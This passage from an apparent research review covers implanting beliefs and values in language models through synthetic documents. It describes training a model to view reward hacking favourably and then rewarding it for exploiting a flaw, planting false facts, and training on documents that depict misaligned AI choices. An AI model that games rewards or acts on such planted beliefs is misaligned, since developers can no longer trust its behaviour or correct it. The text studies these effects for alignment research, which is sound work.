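Jose and Stastny attribute this to an existing association that the new belief had to override. A model has presumably learned in pretraining that reward hacking goes with bad intentions, and documents that discuss hacking at length may strengthen that link even if they praise hacking. Jose and Stastny also wrote 19,000 documents linking reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally. The original model did not seem to make this link. A model trained on these documents and then with reinforcement learning justified its answers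 to moral dilemmas in consequentialist terms much more often. Neither step alone had much effect. Li and colleagues likewise tied a cheese preference to wider values it had no prior connection with.

Another possible explanation is that the model may have accepted everything in the documents and still classed its own hacks as misbehaviour. The sample document praises systems that find a loophole and tell their developers about it, and in one test question the system writes a detailed report on the flaw. The reinforcement learning rewarded the model for exploiting the flaw whether or not it reported anything. The model's favourable ratings of its own hacked answers count against this explanation, though the ratings are also only statements. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that documents about the specific hacks might have worked better. They also used only one model, one set of problems and a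 low-rank update.

### Beliefs trained in and beliefs given in the prompt

An inoculation prompt worked where the documents failed, but in *Believe It or Not* it was the prompted beliefs that collapsed. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, compared prompted beliefs with those trained in through documents more closely, mostly on Qwen3-8B. They trained 25 ordinary SDF models, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact. They also trained a single model on documents about roughly a thousand facts, putting each document's fact before it in a marked field of the prompt, so that the model would learn to believe any new fact placed in that field.

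A response counted as belief only if it acted on the fact and did not cite the prompt as its source. The original model almost always cited the prompt, so its rate on simple questions was 9%. Training on 100 facts raised the rate for new facts to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%. On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the single model came close to the one-fact SDF models for most kinds of fact. It was clearly weaker when a question assumed the truth or the user pushed back.

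The larger, 27-billion-parameter version also acted on the facts about 90% of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases. Most of its apparent belief was compliance with the prompt.

Since a model can learn to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the fact, Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs of disbelief in the activations. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a middle layer's activation is pushing the model towards. They took the lens's top ten words just after the model had read the fact and counted how many meant something like "false" or "mistaken".

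| Model | Fact it had just read | Average count of falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| SDF, one fact | The false fact it had trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF, one fact | False facts from other SDF models | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe the prompt | New false fact | 0.013 |
| Trained to believe the prompt | New true fact | 0.010 |

By this measure, the model did not internally mark the relevant fact as false after either kind of training. But the single model's counts were also low outside the marked field. False statements elsewhere in the system prompt gave a count of 1.74 in the original model and between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones, so the training had weakened the models' internal marking of false statements in general.

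The lens has the same weakness as probes. The researchers challenged the models twice about each of 80 facts. The original model maintained the false fact in 0.6% of conversations and the single model in 47%, which matches the difference in falsity counts. Within the single model, though, a fact's falsity count was unrelated to how often the model maintained it (rank correlation 0.03). After further training that rewarded the model for using facts without citing the prompt, the correlation became −0.37, in the expected direction. That reward targeted nearly the same behaviour as the belief measure, so the higher belief rates it produced are hard to interpret.

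Beliefs trained into the weights did more damage to the model's other knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger asked whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real. The original model gave this a probability of 0.8% on average, the single model 11.6%, and the one-fact SDF models 34.3%. Nutter and colleagues had seen the same side effect with Harry Potter. Firmly implanting one belief apparently makes a model more likely to accept others. Ordinary depth tests don't measure this effect because they cover only the implanted fact.

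### Passing the tests without governing behaviour

In most of these experiments, the implanted beliefs governed the models' behaviour at the time of testing. The models wrote code and made estimates that relied on false facts. The reward-hacking result shows, however, that a belief can pass behavioural tests without governing what the model learns next.

A simple model of learning shows how a language model could pass tests of an added belief even if training strengthens an older, conflicting feature more. Suppose the tendency to hack is h = a·u + b·v, where u is the strength of a "helpful tester" feature that the documents added and v is the strength of an older "rule-breaker" feature. A training step of size η that rewards hacking raises u by ηa and v by ηb, so if a is 0.3 and b is 0.9, the rule-breaker feature grows three times as fast. The language model could still use the helpful-tester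 feature to answer every question about its views on hacking, and so pass every test of belief. If the documents also raised b, hacking would do more harm than without them, as Jose and Stastny found. Nobody has shown that their model works this way, but the behavioural tests would not reveal it if it did.

The charter experiment similarly separated what the model knew from how it behaved. In both cases, the model's statements were the easiest part to change and the least useful for predicting the effects of further training.

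There is less evidence about values than about facts. Slocum and colleagues tested isolated factual claims and say that value judgements may behave differently. The belief about reward hacking was partly a value judgement, and it also contradicted something the model had learned in pretraining, so it is unclear from the experiment which of these made it fail. A simple next step would be to apply the stricter probe to that model before reinforcement learning. If the probe could still separate the implanted claims from true ones, it might have detected a weakness that the eleven behavioural tests did not.

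## The same training content given from the start and given late

Four papers from 2026 compare models of roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters that received the same kind of content earlier or later in training. Three of them concern conduct. Tice and colleagues, and Minder and colleagues in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, varied when a model reads about the values an AI system should have. Sam, Goyal and colleagues, in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when safety material enters the training data. The fourth paper, *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, concerns knowledge. In it, Baek, Monti and colleagues asked whether specialised data such as music notation does more good in pretraining than in fine-tuning alone.

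### How each comparison divides the data

Tice and colleagues trained their early model on 5 billion synthetic tokens during 500 billion tokens of pretraining, and on another 0.5 billion during 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One late model received only the 0.5 billion synthetic tokens in midtraining. The other received the same 0.5 billion after midtraining, in the continued-pretraining run of 1 billion tokens. The early model therefore received eleven times as many synthetic tokens as either late one. In the synthetic documents, an AI system faces a high-stakes choice, takes the aligned action and explains why it rejected the alternative. A second set of models was trained on documents in which the AI takes the misaligned action.

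Minder and colleagues kept the amounts equal. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm and the use of power. A language model then wrote first-person reflections, about 53 tokens each, for about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Each reflection relates the preceding passage to the constitution and cites the relevant articles. It begins with a special marker that later also begins the assistant's turn in post-training conversations. In the larger run, the reflections totaled about 2.7 billion tokens out of 500 billion.

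The early model trained on these reflections throughout pretraining. The late model trained without them until the final tenth of the run, when the learning rate falls to zero. It then trained on the annotated documents again, with the loss computed only on the reflections, so both models learned from the same scored tokens. The match isn't perfect, because the late model processed the annotated documents twice and its final stage took about 73,000 steps instead of 25,000. Each annotated document took up a whole sequence, most of it padding. A third model received the reflections both ways.

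Sam and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Their safety data consisted of harmful web documents rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. Some runs also included harmful text containing a special tag. The models trained only on safe text for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, then on the mixture with safety data for the rest. A control model trained only on safe text throughout.

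In the fourth comparison, the early model read a specialised dataset during pretraining and again in fine-tuning, while the other model met it only in fine-tuning. Baek and colleagues used three datasets of about 300 million tokens each, covering music notation, chemistry and mathematical proofs. If the dataset has D tokens and makes up a share δ of T pretraining tokens, the model reads it

E = Tδ / D

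times. At the highest main setting, 5% of 200 billion tokens, that is 33 times.

| Study | Pretraining | Early model | Late model | Early dose relative to late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9B parameters, 550B tokens | 5.5B synthetic tokens throughout | 0.5B, in the last 50B tokens or in 1B extra tokens | 11 times |
| Minder and colleagues | 1.7B on 100B tokens, 3B on 500B | Reflections throughout | Same reflections in the final stage | Equal |
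| Sam and colleagues | 1.7B on 600B tokens | Safety data from the first token | Safety data from 20% or 60% onwards | 1.25 or 2.5 times |
| Baek and colleagues | 1B on 200B tokens | Dataset in pretraining and fine-tuning | Dataset in fine-tuning only | Varies, with up to 33 extra passes |

### Before and after post-training

Tice and colleagues tested their models on 4,174 questions that each offer one aligned and one misaligned action. They had generated synthetic documents for the scenarios in 2,671 of these questions and none for the other 1,503. The table gives the share of questions on which the model chose the misaligned action, with the held-out questions in the last column.

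| Synthetic documents | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 34.9% | 29.2% |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| Aligned AI, midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 21.6% |
| Aligned AI, continued pretraining | 0.9% | 15.2% | 12.6% |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 19.0% |
| Misaligned AI, midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 37.9% |
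| Misaligned AI, continued pretraining | 73.5% | 45.7% | 39.0% |

The later the base models saw the documents, the more their behaviour changed, in both directions. Post-training removed most of this difference for the aligned documents. The model given them early scored 13.2% and the model given them in continued pretraining scored 15.2%, with standard errors of 1.5 and 0.7 points across eight wordings of the prompt. These errors don't include variation between training runs. With a system prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the models scored 9.3% and 9.4%.

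Tice and colleagues repeated the comparison with models whose web text contained little discussion of AI. With instructions only, the continued-pretraining model did better (11.9% against 15.6%), but with the system prompt the early model did better (7.3% against 12.4%). Continued pretraining therefore came close to giving the content from the start on this test.

The continued-pretraining model lost a larger share of its advantage in post-training than the early model did. Before post-training, its misalignment rate was 43.8 points below that of the model without synthetic documents. Afterwards the gap was 19.7 points, or 45% of the original. The early model kept 61% of its gap and the midtraining model 28%. These percentages are rough because the base and post-trained tests used different prompts. Tice and colleagues suspect that their post-training data pulled the aligned models in a different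 direction, since its safety examples dealt with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and not with deception or power-seeking by an AI.

Timing mattered more clearly for the misaligned documents. The model trained on them throughout ended up 8 points less misaligned than the model trained on no synthetic documents, while both late models ended up about 10 points more misaligned. A researcher who used continued pretraining to estimate the effect of these documents in a full pretraining run would therefore have got the direction wrong. As a possible explanation, Tice and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that a model with plenty of exposure to bad behaviour is easier to steer away from it in post-training.

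Minder and colleagues saw nearly the opposite pattern. On 678 four-option questions about following the constitution, their early 3-billion-parameter model scored 52.1% at the end of pretraining and an untreated model scored 49.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.23). After identical post-training, they scored 66.7% and 55.2%. Another test uses moral dilemmas that the training never targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must choose between reporting them and hiding them to keep the drug available. The early model's lead, measured by how often each model chose a risky action, grew from 2.8 points before post-training to 18.2 points after it.

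So testing the base models would have made late training look better than it was in one study and missed almost all of the benefit of early training in the other. Both kinds of training have to be evaluated after post-training.

### How far recency explains the results

The most obvious explanation for a strong late effect is recency, meaning that a model's behaviour reflects the text it trained on last more than text it trained on much earlier. Tice and colleagues' base models fit this idea, since half a billion synthetic tokens at the end of training changed their behaviour more than 5.5 billion spread over the whole run.

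A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the influence of a document fades by a factor of e^(−n/τ) after n further tokens of training. If synthetic documents make up a share d of the last T tokens, their combined influence, expressed as an equivalent number of fresh tokens, is

S = dτ(1 − e^(−T/τ))

Nobody has measured τ for such documents. If τ were 25 billion tokens, a value invented for illustration, the early model's steady 1% over 550 billion tokens would give S = 0.25 billion, and the continued-pretraining run's 50% over 1 billion tokens would give S = 0.49 billion. A much smaller amount of the same content can therefore have about twice the effect if it is recent and concentrated.

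The midtraining result doesn't fit the fading model, though. Both models read the same synthetic documents at the same 1% concentration during midtraining, and the early model had read 5 billion more before that. Under the fading model, the early model could never be behind (0.25 billion against 0.22 billion for the midtraining model). Yet before post-training, the midtraining model had moved further in both directions, to 6.0% against the early model's 9.2% with aligned documents and to 67.2% against 50.8% with misaligned ones. Perhaps the documents taught the early model less during midtraining because it could already predict them well, so they produced a small loss and small gradients.

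Fading also can't explain why the order of the two models reversed after post-training, with the midtraining model finishing 11 points worse than the early one. If fading were the only cause, post-training should shrink the influence of old documents by the same factor in both models, leaving their order unchanged. The extra 5 billion tokens evidently had an effect that post-training removed more slowly. Those tokens differed from the late ones in both timing and amount, so the result doesn't show which difference made the effect last.

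The learning rate may also contribute. It fell to zero at the end of midtraining, and the researchers raised it to 0.000225, three-quarters of its pretraining peak, for the continued-pretraining run. That run lasted only about 240 steps, and half of its text concerned one subject. In Jain and colleagues' small models, the learning rate determined whether fine-tuning added a wrapper around an old ability or replaced it, so a lower learning rate in the late stage might have produced a different result.

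The equal-dose comparison limits how much recency can explain. If recent text simply counted for more, Minder and colleagues' late model should have matched or beaten the early one on every test. It did so on resistance to jailbreaks, and the researchers suggest that recent exposure to the reflections strengthened the refusals it learned in post-training. But it did no better than the untreated model on the dilemmas and gained little on the constitution questions.

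### Refusals, values and separable representations

The jailbreak tests combined eight sets of attacks, from plain harmful requests to prompts that an attacking model refined over several rounds, and measured whether a model declined. The dilemmas offer two defensible-sounding actions, so a model can't do well by recognising a harmful request. Minder and colleagues also used the dilemmas to rank sixteen values by how often each model's choices favoured them. Truthfulness and justice ranked highest for the two models with early reflections, while learning and creativity ranked highest for both the late model and the untreated one.

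The researchers then asked another language model which values the constitution ranks above others. The early models agreed with that ordering on 75% and 65% of the pairs it ranked, and the other models on 28% to 32%. With only sixteen values, no single model's agreement differed significantly from the 50% expected by chance, so the difference between the two groups is suggestive at best. The early models' advantage on dilemmas did not extend to resisting correction by humans, where the untreated model did best.

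When Minder and colleagues disrupted the finished models in ways that broke their refusals, the early models kept most of their lead on values. This fits the idea that refusal is a shallow habit and that values learned early are more deeply embedded. But the early models already led on values before the disruption, and the tests for refusals and values are very different.

Tice and colleagues used tests that were closer to the training data. They wrote the synthetic documents around the test scenarios, with about 2,800 aligned documents for each question. The held-out questions came from other texts on AI safety but had the same format, with two options, one of which developers would clearly prefer. Stories about virtuous AI characters improved scores much less than the scenario documents did. Tice and colleagues think this may be because the stories were less similar to the questions. Late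 training may be better at teaching a model what an AI does in a familiar kind of scenario than at changing its choices in unfamiliar ones.

For Sam and colleagues, the best time to introduce safety data depended on how they generated text from the model. With ordinary sampling, the safest base and instruction-tuned models were those whose safety data began after 20% or 60% of pretraining. The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe, probably because it had never learned to recognise harmful content. With a search method that drops any continuation after which the model predicts the harmful-content tag, starting at 0% was best, since the model had the most time to learn what the tag goes with. The exception was an attack that optimises a string of characters to make the model comply. Models that started at 20% or 60% resisted this attack better under the search method, while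 the starting point made no noticeable difference under ordinary sampling.

Sam and colleagues also trained linear probes to separate safe from harmful web text. Introducing safety data earlier made the two easier to separate in the last layer, slightly in models without the tags and more in models with them. The trend was similar in the first and thirteenth layers. The models' representations therefore differed with the timing of the safety data. But the models that best separated safe from harmful text were not the ones that behaved most safely under ordinary sampling.

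In these results, timing is confounded with quantity. A model that starts on the safety mixture 60% of the way through training sees only two-fifths as much of it as one that starts at 0%. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety data did not consistently produce a safer model, so timing must matter beyond quantity. That doesn't quite follow, since a moderate amount could be best regardless of when it is given. Separating the two effects would require a model that starts at 0% with the smaller amount spread over the whole run.

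### Whether post-training draws on the early data

If most of the early model's advantage appears only in post-training, the content of post-training should matter a lot. Minder and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the same 300,000 prompts with two sets of answers. One set came from the model that had written the reflections, with the constitution in its instructions. The other was the original answers from public datasets. The early model made its large gain on the dilemmas only with the answers from the model that wrote the reflections. Minder and colleagues call this effect persona binding, meaning that post-training attaches the assistant to a character the model learned in pretraining. Opening the assistant's turn with the special marker mattered much less than the choice of answers.

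The late model had trained on the style of the matching answers more recently than the early model, yet its results on the dilemmas resembled the untreated model's. This suggests that familiarity with the style alone does not explain the early model's results.

To test whether content from pretraining reaches the assistant, the researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then gave the model prompts to which that article was relevant. They did this separately for five articles. The early model still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate on average, and cited four of the five at least sometimes. The untreated model, which had never seen the article mentioned, never cited it. The test shows that the assistant can draw on something learned only in pretraining. It is weaker evidence about timing, because the reported comparison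 is with the untreated model and not with the late one.

The share of safety examples in post-training mattered less. Minder and colleagues varied it from 0% to 60%, and the early models did better on values at every setting. More safety examples mainly improved jailbreak resistance, with little further gain above 5%.

This may explain part of the disagreement with Tice and colleagues, who used a public post-training mixture unrelated to their synthetic documents. If the effect of early data appears only after matching post-training, their early model could have had an advantage that its post-training didn't bring out. They could test this by adding conversations in which the assistant reasons like the AI systems in their documents to the post-training of both the early and late models.

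### Scale and repetition

Minder and colleagues report that the early model's lead over the late one grew between their two run sizes, from about 4 points to 19 on the dilemmas and from about 7 points to 14 on the hardest third of the constitution questions. The difference stayed roughly constant on the full set of constitution questions and on jailbreaks.

The evidence for growth comes from only two runs, and the smaller one showed hardly any effect to measure. In that run, all five versions of the model chose risky actions in 62.7% to 67.0% of dilemmas and ranked the sixteen values similarly. The larger run had 76% more parameters and five times as many tokens, so the comparison can't separate the effect of model size from that of longer training. Each version was also trained only once. Still, anyone who tried only the small run would have concluded that early training has no effect on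 dilemmas.

Size alone can't explain why the studies disagree. Tice and colleagues' models had more than twice as many parameters as the largest of Minder and colleagues' models and trained on slightly more tokens, yet the model given the content from the start and the one given it in continued pretraining ended with similar results.

Baek and colleagues found a similar trend for music notation. The gap in prediction loss between early exposure and fine-tuning alone kept widening as model size increased from 300 million to 3 billion parameters. At 1 billion parameters, early exposure lowered the loss on unseen music by 2.0%, on proofs by 1.5% and on chemistry by 0.8%. These reductions are small, but a model without early exposure needed 1.75, 1.56 and 1.40 times as many pretraining tokens, respectively, to match them.

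The proposed explanation is overfitting, in which a model learns the particular documents instead of what they have in common. During fine-tuning the model reads only the dataset and starts to overfit after about five passes. In pretraining the dataset is a small part of each batch, and the general text around it keeps the model from memorising it. A model that had already read the music dataset 33 times in pretraining overfitted less in fine-tuning than one seeing it for the first time. Larger models memorise more easily, so they benefit more from having the dataset mixed with general text.

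Repetition eventually does harm in pretraining too. Baek and colleagues describe the loss on unseen text from the dataset as a sum of two power laws plus a constant:

L = A·T^b + C + G·T^g, with b < 0 and 0 < g < 1

The first term is the falling part of the training loss, which dominates early in training. The last term is the widening gap between the loss on text the model has read and on text it hasn't, which dominates later. The terms depend on δ, so with a larger share of specialised data, the model learns that data faster and overfits sooner. Based on runs with shares of up to 5%, the formula predicted that overfitting would begin at about 70 billion tokens with a 10% share, and the measured curve matched closely.

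With a small dataset, late exposure worked better. The researchers cut the music data to 30 million tokens and compared mixtures that included music from the start with a late run, which continued their own checkpoint at 180 billion tokens for another 20 billion with 1% music. The late run beat every from-the-start mixture, including one with 0.1% music over the full 200 billion tokens, which made the same 6.7 passes through the music data. With only 3 million tokens of music, both approaches overfitted badly.

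The synthetic document sets in safety experiments, such as that of Li and colleagues, can be about as small as the 30-million-token set. If so few documents were spread over a full pretraining run, they would either make up a tiny share of the data or have to be repeated many times, and neither is clearly better than adding them at the end. Adding content early seems to require a lot of distinct text. Minder and colleagues had more than 51 million different reflections in their larger run.

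The benefit also depends on how unfamiliar the content is. In a translation experiment with 160-million-parameter models, Baek and colleagues varied how much ordinary Japanese text the pretraining data contained. As the Japanese share fell from 10% to 0.1%, the gain from putting English–Japanese sentence pairs into pretraining rose from about 2% to 5%. By analogy, early exposure might help more with an unusual value than with one that is already common in web text, but none of the studies of conduct varied how familiar the content was.

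### What further training removed

Tice and colleagues tested durability by training their post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of ordinary Python exercises and multiple-choice questions that the models had seen in midtraining, now in chat form. They call this benign tampering because it resembles what a user who wants a better programming assistant might do. The models generally kept the misalignment rates they had at the end of post-training throughout this extra training. The researchers found no sign of a return to earlier behaviour, which others call elasticity.

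The test was mild because it used about a fifth as many tokens as the supervised fine-tuning before it, and none of its data was about how an AI should behave. Tice and colleagues report the result for their models as a group and don't discuss whether early and late versions differed in durability.

Minder and colleagues trained each finished model on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. Every version then scored lower on the constitution questions and the dilemmas, though the models with early reflections stayed ahead. Those models' jailbreak resistance did not prevent a rise in compliance with plain harmful requests, which went from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Adding 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training data brought compliance back to about 2% in every version and restored most of the lost performance on values.

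The chemistry training also made the models worse at answering multiple-choice questions with a single letter. The total probability on the four answer letters fell from 0.60 to 0.14 in the early model and from 0.86 to 0.12 in the untreated model. The researchers therefore scored these models on the constitution questions by having them complete a sentence. Comparisons among the chemistry-trained models are still valid, but the size of the drop from before the chemistry training is less certain.

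Sam and colleagues further trained their models with a single pass through the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and they consider the results their clearest evidence that timing matters. Under the tag-based search method, the model with safety data from the start was the most robust. Under ordinary sampling, they describe the best starting point inconsistently, as 20% to 60% of the way through pretraining in the abstract, 20% in the results and 0% or 20% in a figure caption. An earlier start thus seems to have mattered more after the mathematics training than before it, when the 60% start was among the safest. This would be expected if further training more easily undid the effects of safety data introduced late, though the 60% model was also trained on the least safety data.

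Baek and colleagues found that fine-tuning damaged a model's existing knowledge less when the model had seen the subject early. A model that already knew some chemistry had less to learn, so fine-tuning changed it less and its predictions of general web text worsened less. They also tested whether replay could replace early exposure by mixing 10% or 20% general text into music fine-tuning. Replay slowed overfitting, and 10% helped the model that had seen no music in pretraining, but that model still did much worse than the one with early exposure fine-tuned without replay. Replay therefore protected old knowledge but did not replace early exposure. In the chemistry experiment, by contrast, a small amount of replay restored the assistant's safety behaviour in every model.

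### Where the late models started

In all four papers, the late models were closely related to the early models they were compared with. Minder and colleagues resumed from their own untreated run, at a point before its learning rate began to fall. Baek and colleagues used their own checkpoint, and Sam and colleagues changed the data in the middle of a run. Tice and colleagues started from a checkpoint made for *Deep Ignorance*, an earlier paper that shares an author with theirs, and closely followed that paper's training setup for the models they trained from scratch.

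That makes the comparisons cleaner, but also less like the experiment most researchers can run. A group that downloads a finished model such as Llama 3.1 8B doesn't know exactly what data the model was pretrained on, and that data probably included plenty of discussion about how AI systems behave. The finished model's learning rate has also fallen, whereas Minder and colleagues began their late stage while the rate was still at its peak. Many downloaded models have also been post-trained, but none of these late models had been when the new content was introduced.

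Tice and colleagues' recipe could help measure how much the starting point matters without a new pretraining run. Someone could run the same 1 billion tokens of continued pretraining on the paper's baseline and on an unrelated released base model of about the same size, then give both the same post-training. If the two models kept similar shares of the effect, it would be safer to apply the existing comparisons of early and late training to downloaded models.

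## What later fine-tuning does to dispositions added by continued pretraining

A base model that has learned a disposition from documents still goes through post-training, and often through more fine-tuning by its users. The comparisons of early and late training used only fairly mild further training to test whether the disposition lasts. Other researchers have tried to predict how fast such a disposition fades, or have trained against it.

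### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that a fine-tuned language model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining, which they call elasticity. Their argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. A program can use a model's predictions to compress text, storing each token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. Lowering the training loss is therefore the same as compressing the training data better.

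They treat everything the model has trained on as one pool. The probability of any text in the pool is the average of its probabilities in the separate datasets, weighted by size:

p = (|D₁|·p₁ + |D₂|·p₂ + |D₃|·p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

Here D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ is the much smaller alignment data, and D₃ is a small set from later fine-tuning. A model of limited size can't capture every detail of the pool. Under certain assumptions about how probability is spread over possible texts, Ji and colleagues prove that as D₃ grows,

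dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), where l = |D₃|/|D₂| and k = |D₁|/|D₂|

The quantity γ measures how poorly the model compresses a dataset, and Θ means "proportional to, up to a constant factor". (This definition of γ follows the paper's explanation; the printed formula has the opposite sign.) The result applies when l is far below 1 and k far above 1. If there are 1,000 times as many pretraining tokens as alignment tokens, further training worsens the model's compression of the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as fast as its compression of the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the larger dataset is the stiffer spring and the same force stretches the weaker one further.

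A simpler argument gives the same ratio. Suppose training on D₁ and D₂ together has reached the lowest possible total loss, n₁L₁ + n₂L₂, where n is the number of tokens and L the average loss per token. A small change in the weights then leaves the total unchanged to a first approximation, so

n₁ΔL₁ = −n₂ΔL₂

If D₁ is 1,000 times as large as D₂, a change that raises L₂ by 0.1 lowers L₁ by only 0.0001. In this version one loss rises as the other falls, whereas in the theorem both get worse. Both arguments assume that the model has reached the best compromise across all its training data, as if it had trained on all of it at once.

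### Predictions for a small set of documents

One main test by Li and colleagues used 41 million tokens of synthetic documents. A model like Olmo 3 is pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens, about 144,000 times as many, so the documents' influence should be extremely fragile compared with that of the pretraining data.

Tice and colleagues' early model was trained on 11 times as many synthetic tokens as either of their late models. If dataset size works like stiffness, the same post-training should erode the late documents' influence about 11 times as fast. But the early model kept 61% of its advantage after post-training, and the late models kept 45% and 28%. If the advantages decayed exponentially, the late models' advantages faded only 1.6 and 2.6 times as fast as the early model's. The theory predicts faster fading for the late models, but by a much larger factor. Dataset size also can't explain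 why the two late models differed so much, since they were trained on the same number of synthetic tokens.

One reason may be that the theory ignores order, so half a billion tokens count the same at the beginning of training as at the end. In real training, recent text has more influence, as it did in Tice and colleagues' base models before post-training. The theorem also usually doesn't cover post-training that follows a small document set. A typical instruction-tuning run of 100 million tokens is more than twice as large as a 41-million-token document set, so l is above 2, while the theorem covers values far below 1.

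### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. To test resistance, they fine-tuned a base model on a dataset in three equal parts and saved a copy after each part. They then trained later copies on answers written by earlier ones, which moves the model back, and earlier copies on answers written by later ones, which moves it forward. Training loss was lower for the backward training in all 27 comparisons, across three datasets and three Llama models. The gap ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096.

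This evidence is weaker than it looks because the two directions use different text, and answers from a copy with less fine-tuning might be easier to predict. Every copy had also already been fine-tuned, so the test doesn't measure a return to pretraining behaviour.

In the rebound test, models were fine-tuned on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of one kind, such as positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more examples of the first kind scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The decline slowed after an early fall, which was steeper in larger Qwen models and in copies of TinyLlama with more pretraining (3 trillion tokens against 2 trillion).

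The formula predicts the TinyLlama result, since more pretraining means a larger k. The main rebound result is harder to reconcile with the formula. More positive examples mean a larger D₂ and a smaller k, so the trait should fade more slowly, not faster. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem depends on an assumed probability distribution, and that cost prevented them from testing elasticity across all of pretraining and alignment. Tice and colleagues looked for elasticity in their own models after further benign training and found no sign of it.

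### The trading-ship task

The charter experiment of Baines and colleagues tests a disposition learned from documents against later evidence for a rival disposition. In an invented world, an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs. Under the charter, a crew qualifies for a run if its skill at least matches the run's difficulty, it has done fewer than three runs that week, and it holds any required specialty. The run goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest, then the one with more deferrals that quarter, then the one with the lower registry rank. The charter never mentions cost, but under the rival rule the dispatcher picks the lowest total quote.

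In one training example, a run of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. Kest, with a skill of 5, is the only crew that qualifies. Its quote is 40 + 20 × 3 × 5 + 65 = 405 coins, and the next cheapest is 510. Both rules pick Kest, so the example is ambiguous. The model answers in a single line with no explanation.

Each model went through three stages:

1. Document training, starting from a base model and updating all weights. The models were Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and GLM-4.5-Air (110 billion). They read between 1 million and 1 billion tokens of synthetic documents, mixed with an equal amount of replay. Some read about charter-following dispatchers, others about profit-seeking ones, and a control read only ordinary text.
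2. Instruction tuning on 100 million tokens of ordinary assistant conversations.
3. Task fine-tuning with LoRA on 8,192 assignment examples, each shown twice.

The researchers then tested the models on cases where the two rules disagree. The table gives results for GLM-4.5-Air with 190 million tokens of documents. Each cell covers 3,000 decisions and gives the share of charter choices, then the share of cheapest-crew choices. The remaining answers named another crew or were unreadable.

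| Documents about | Before task fine-tuning | Ambiguous examples only | 2% favour the cheapest crew | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The charter | 33% / 14% | 90% / 7% | 13% / 82% | 92% / 5% |
| Neither (control) | 16% / 7% | 37% / 55% | 5% / 92% | 77% / 9% |
| Profit | 19% / 30% | 5% / 92% | 0% / 62% | 38% / 46% |

When all the fine-tuning examples were ambiguous, the charter documents raised charter-following by 53 points over the control. When 164 examples favoured the cheapest crew, the documents raised it by 8 points. The control model, which had never read about the charter, went from 37% to 77% charter-following when just 164 of its examples favoured the charter.

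Baines and colleagues write that the conflicting examples reverse the preference in either direction, but the profit-trained model still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's crew.

Adding more documents barely helped. With 1 billion tokens about the charter, the model followed it 89% of the time after ambiguous fine-tuning and 17% after conflicting fine-tuning, only four points more than with 190 million. The documents had no effect on the smallest Gemma model at any amount. The conflicting examples also made the charter model less likely to make the charter's choice as it became more expensive relative to the cheapest crew, whereas price hardly affected the model with ambiguous fine-tuning.

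### How much text reversed the preference

Baines and colleagues give three sizes for the conflicting data: 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens. The 164 examples have 300 to 1,200 tokens each, so they total at least 49,200, which rules out 45,000. A total of 80,000 would mean an average of about 490 tokens per example, which is within that range. Training used each example twice, so 180,000 is plausible as the total number of tokens processed.

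The 190 million tokens of documents also need adjusting, because they are about 47.5 million distinct tokens shown four times. The ratio of document tokens to conflicting tokens is about 600 if both counts include only distinct text, and about 1,100 if both include everything the model read. Dividing 190 million by 45,000 would give more than 4,000, which is too high.

The imbalance is much larger if we count only the tokens that contributed to the loss. Task fine-tuning computed the loss only on the model's answers, which made up about 2% of each example, so the conflicting answers came to roughly 1,600 tokens per pass. But token counts are a poor measure of evidence here, because the examples had the same form as the test, while most of the documents were manuals, memos and news stories about dispatchers. The learning rate was also ten times higher in task fine-tuning than in document training.

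### Rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated

Developers hope that documents can teach behaviour they cannot demonstrate. To test this, Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven deciding rules, the weekly limit and the deferral tie-break, out of the fine-tuning examples but kept them in the documents. This time every example followed the charter, so the fine-tuning gave no evidence against it.

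All the models, including the control, learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly. On the two missing rules, the charter documents raised GLM-4.5-Air from 19% to 53% and Gemma 3 27B from 26% to 37%. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents containing worked cases on those two rules with general descriptions of dispatchers obeying them.

In a separate test on Gemma 3 12B with ambiguous fine-tuning, the full documents raised charter-following from 22% to 65%, while documents that described the rules without any worked cases raised it only to 37%. Much of what looked like a general disposition apparently came from examples of the task in the documents.

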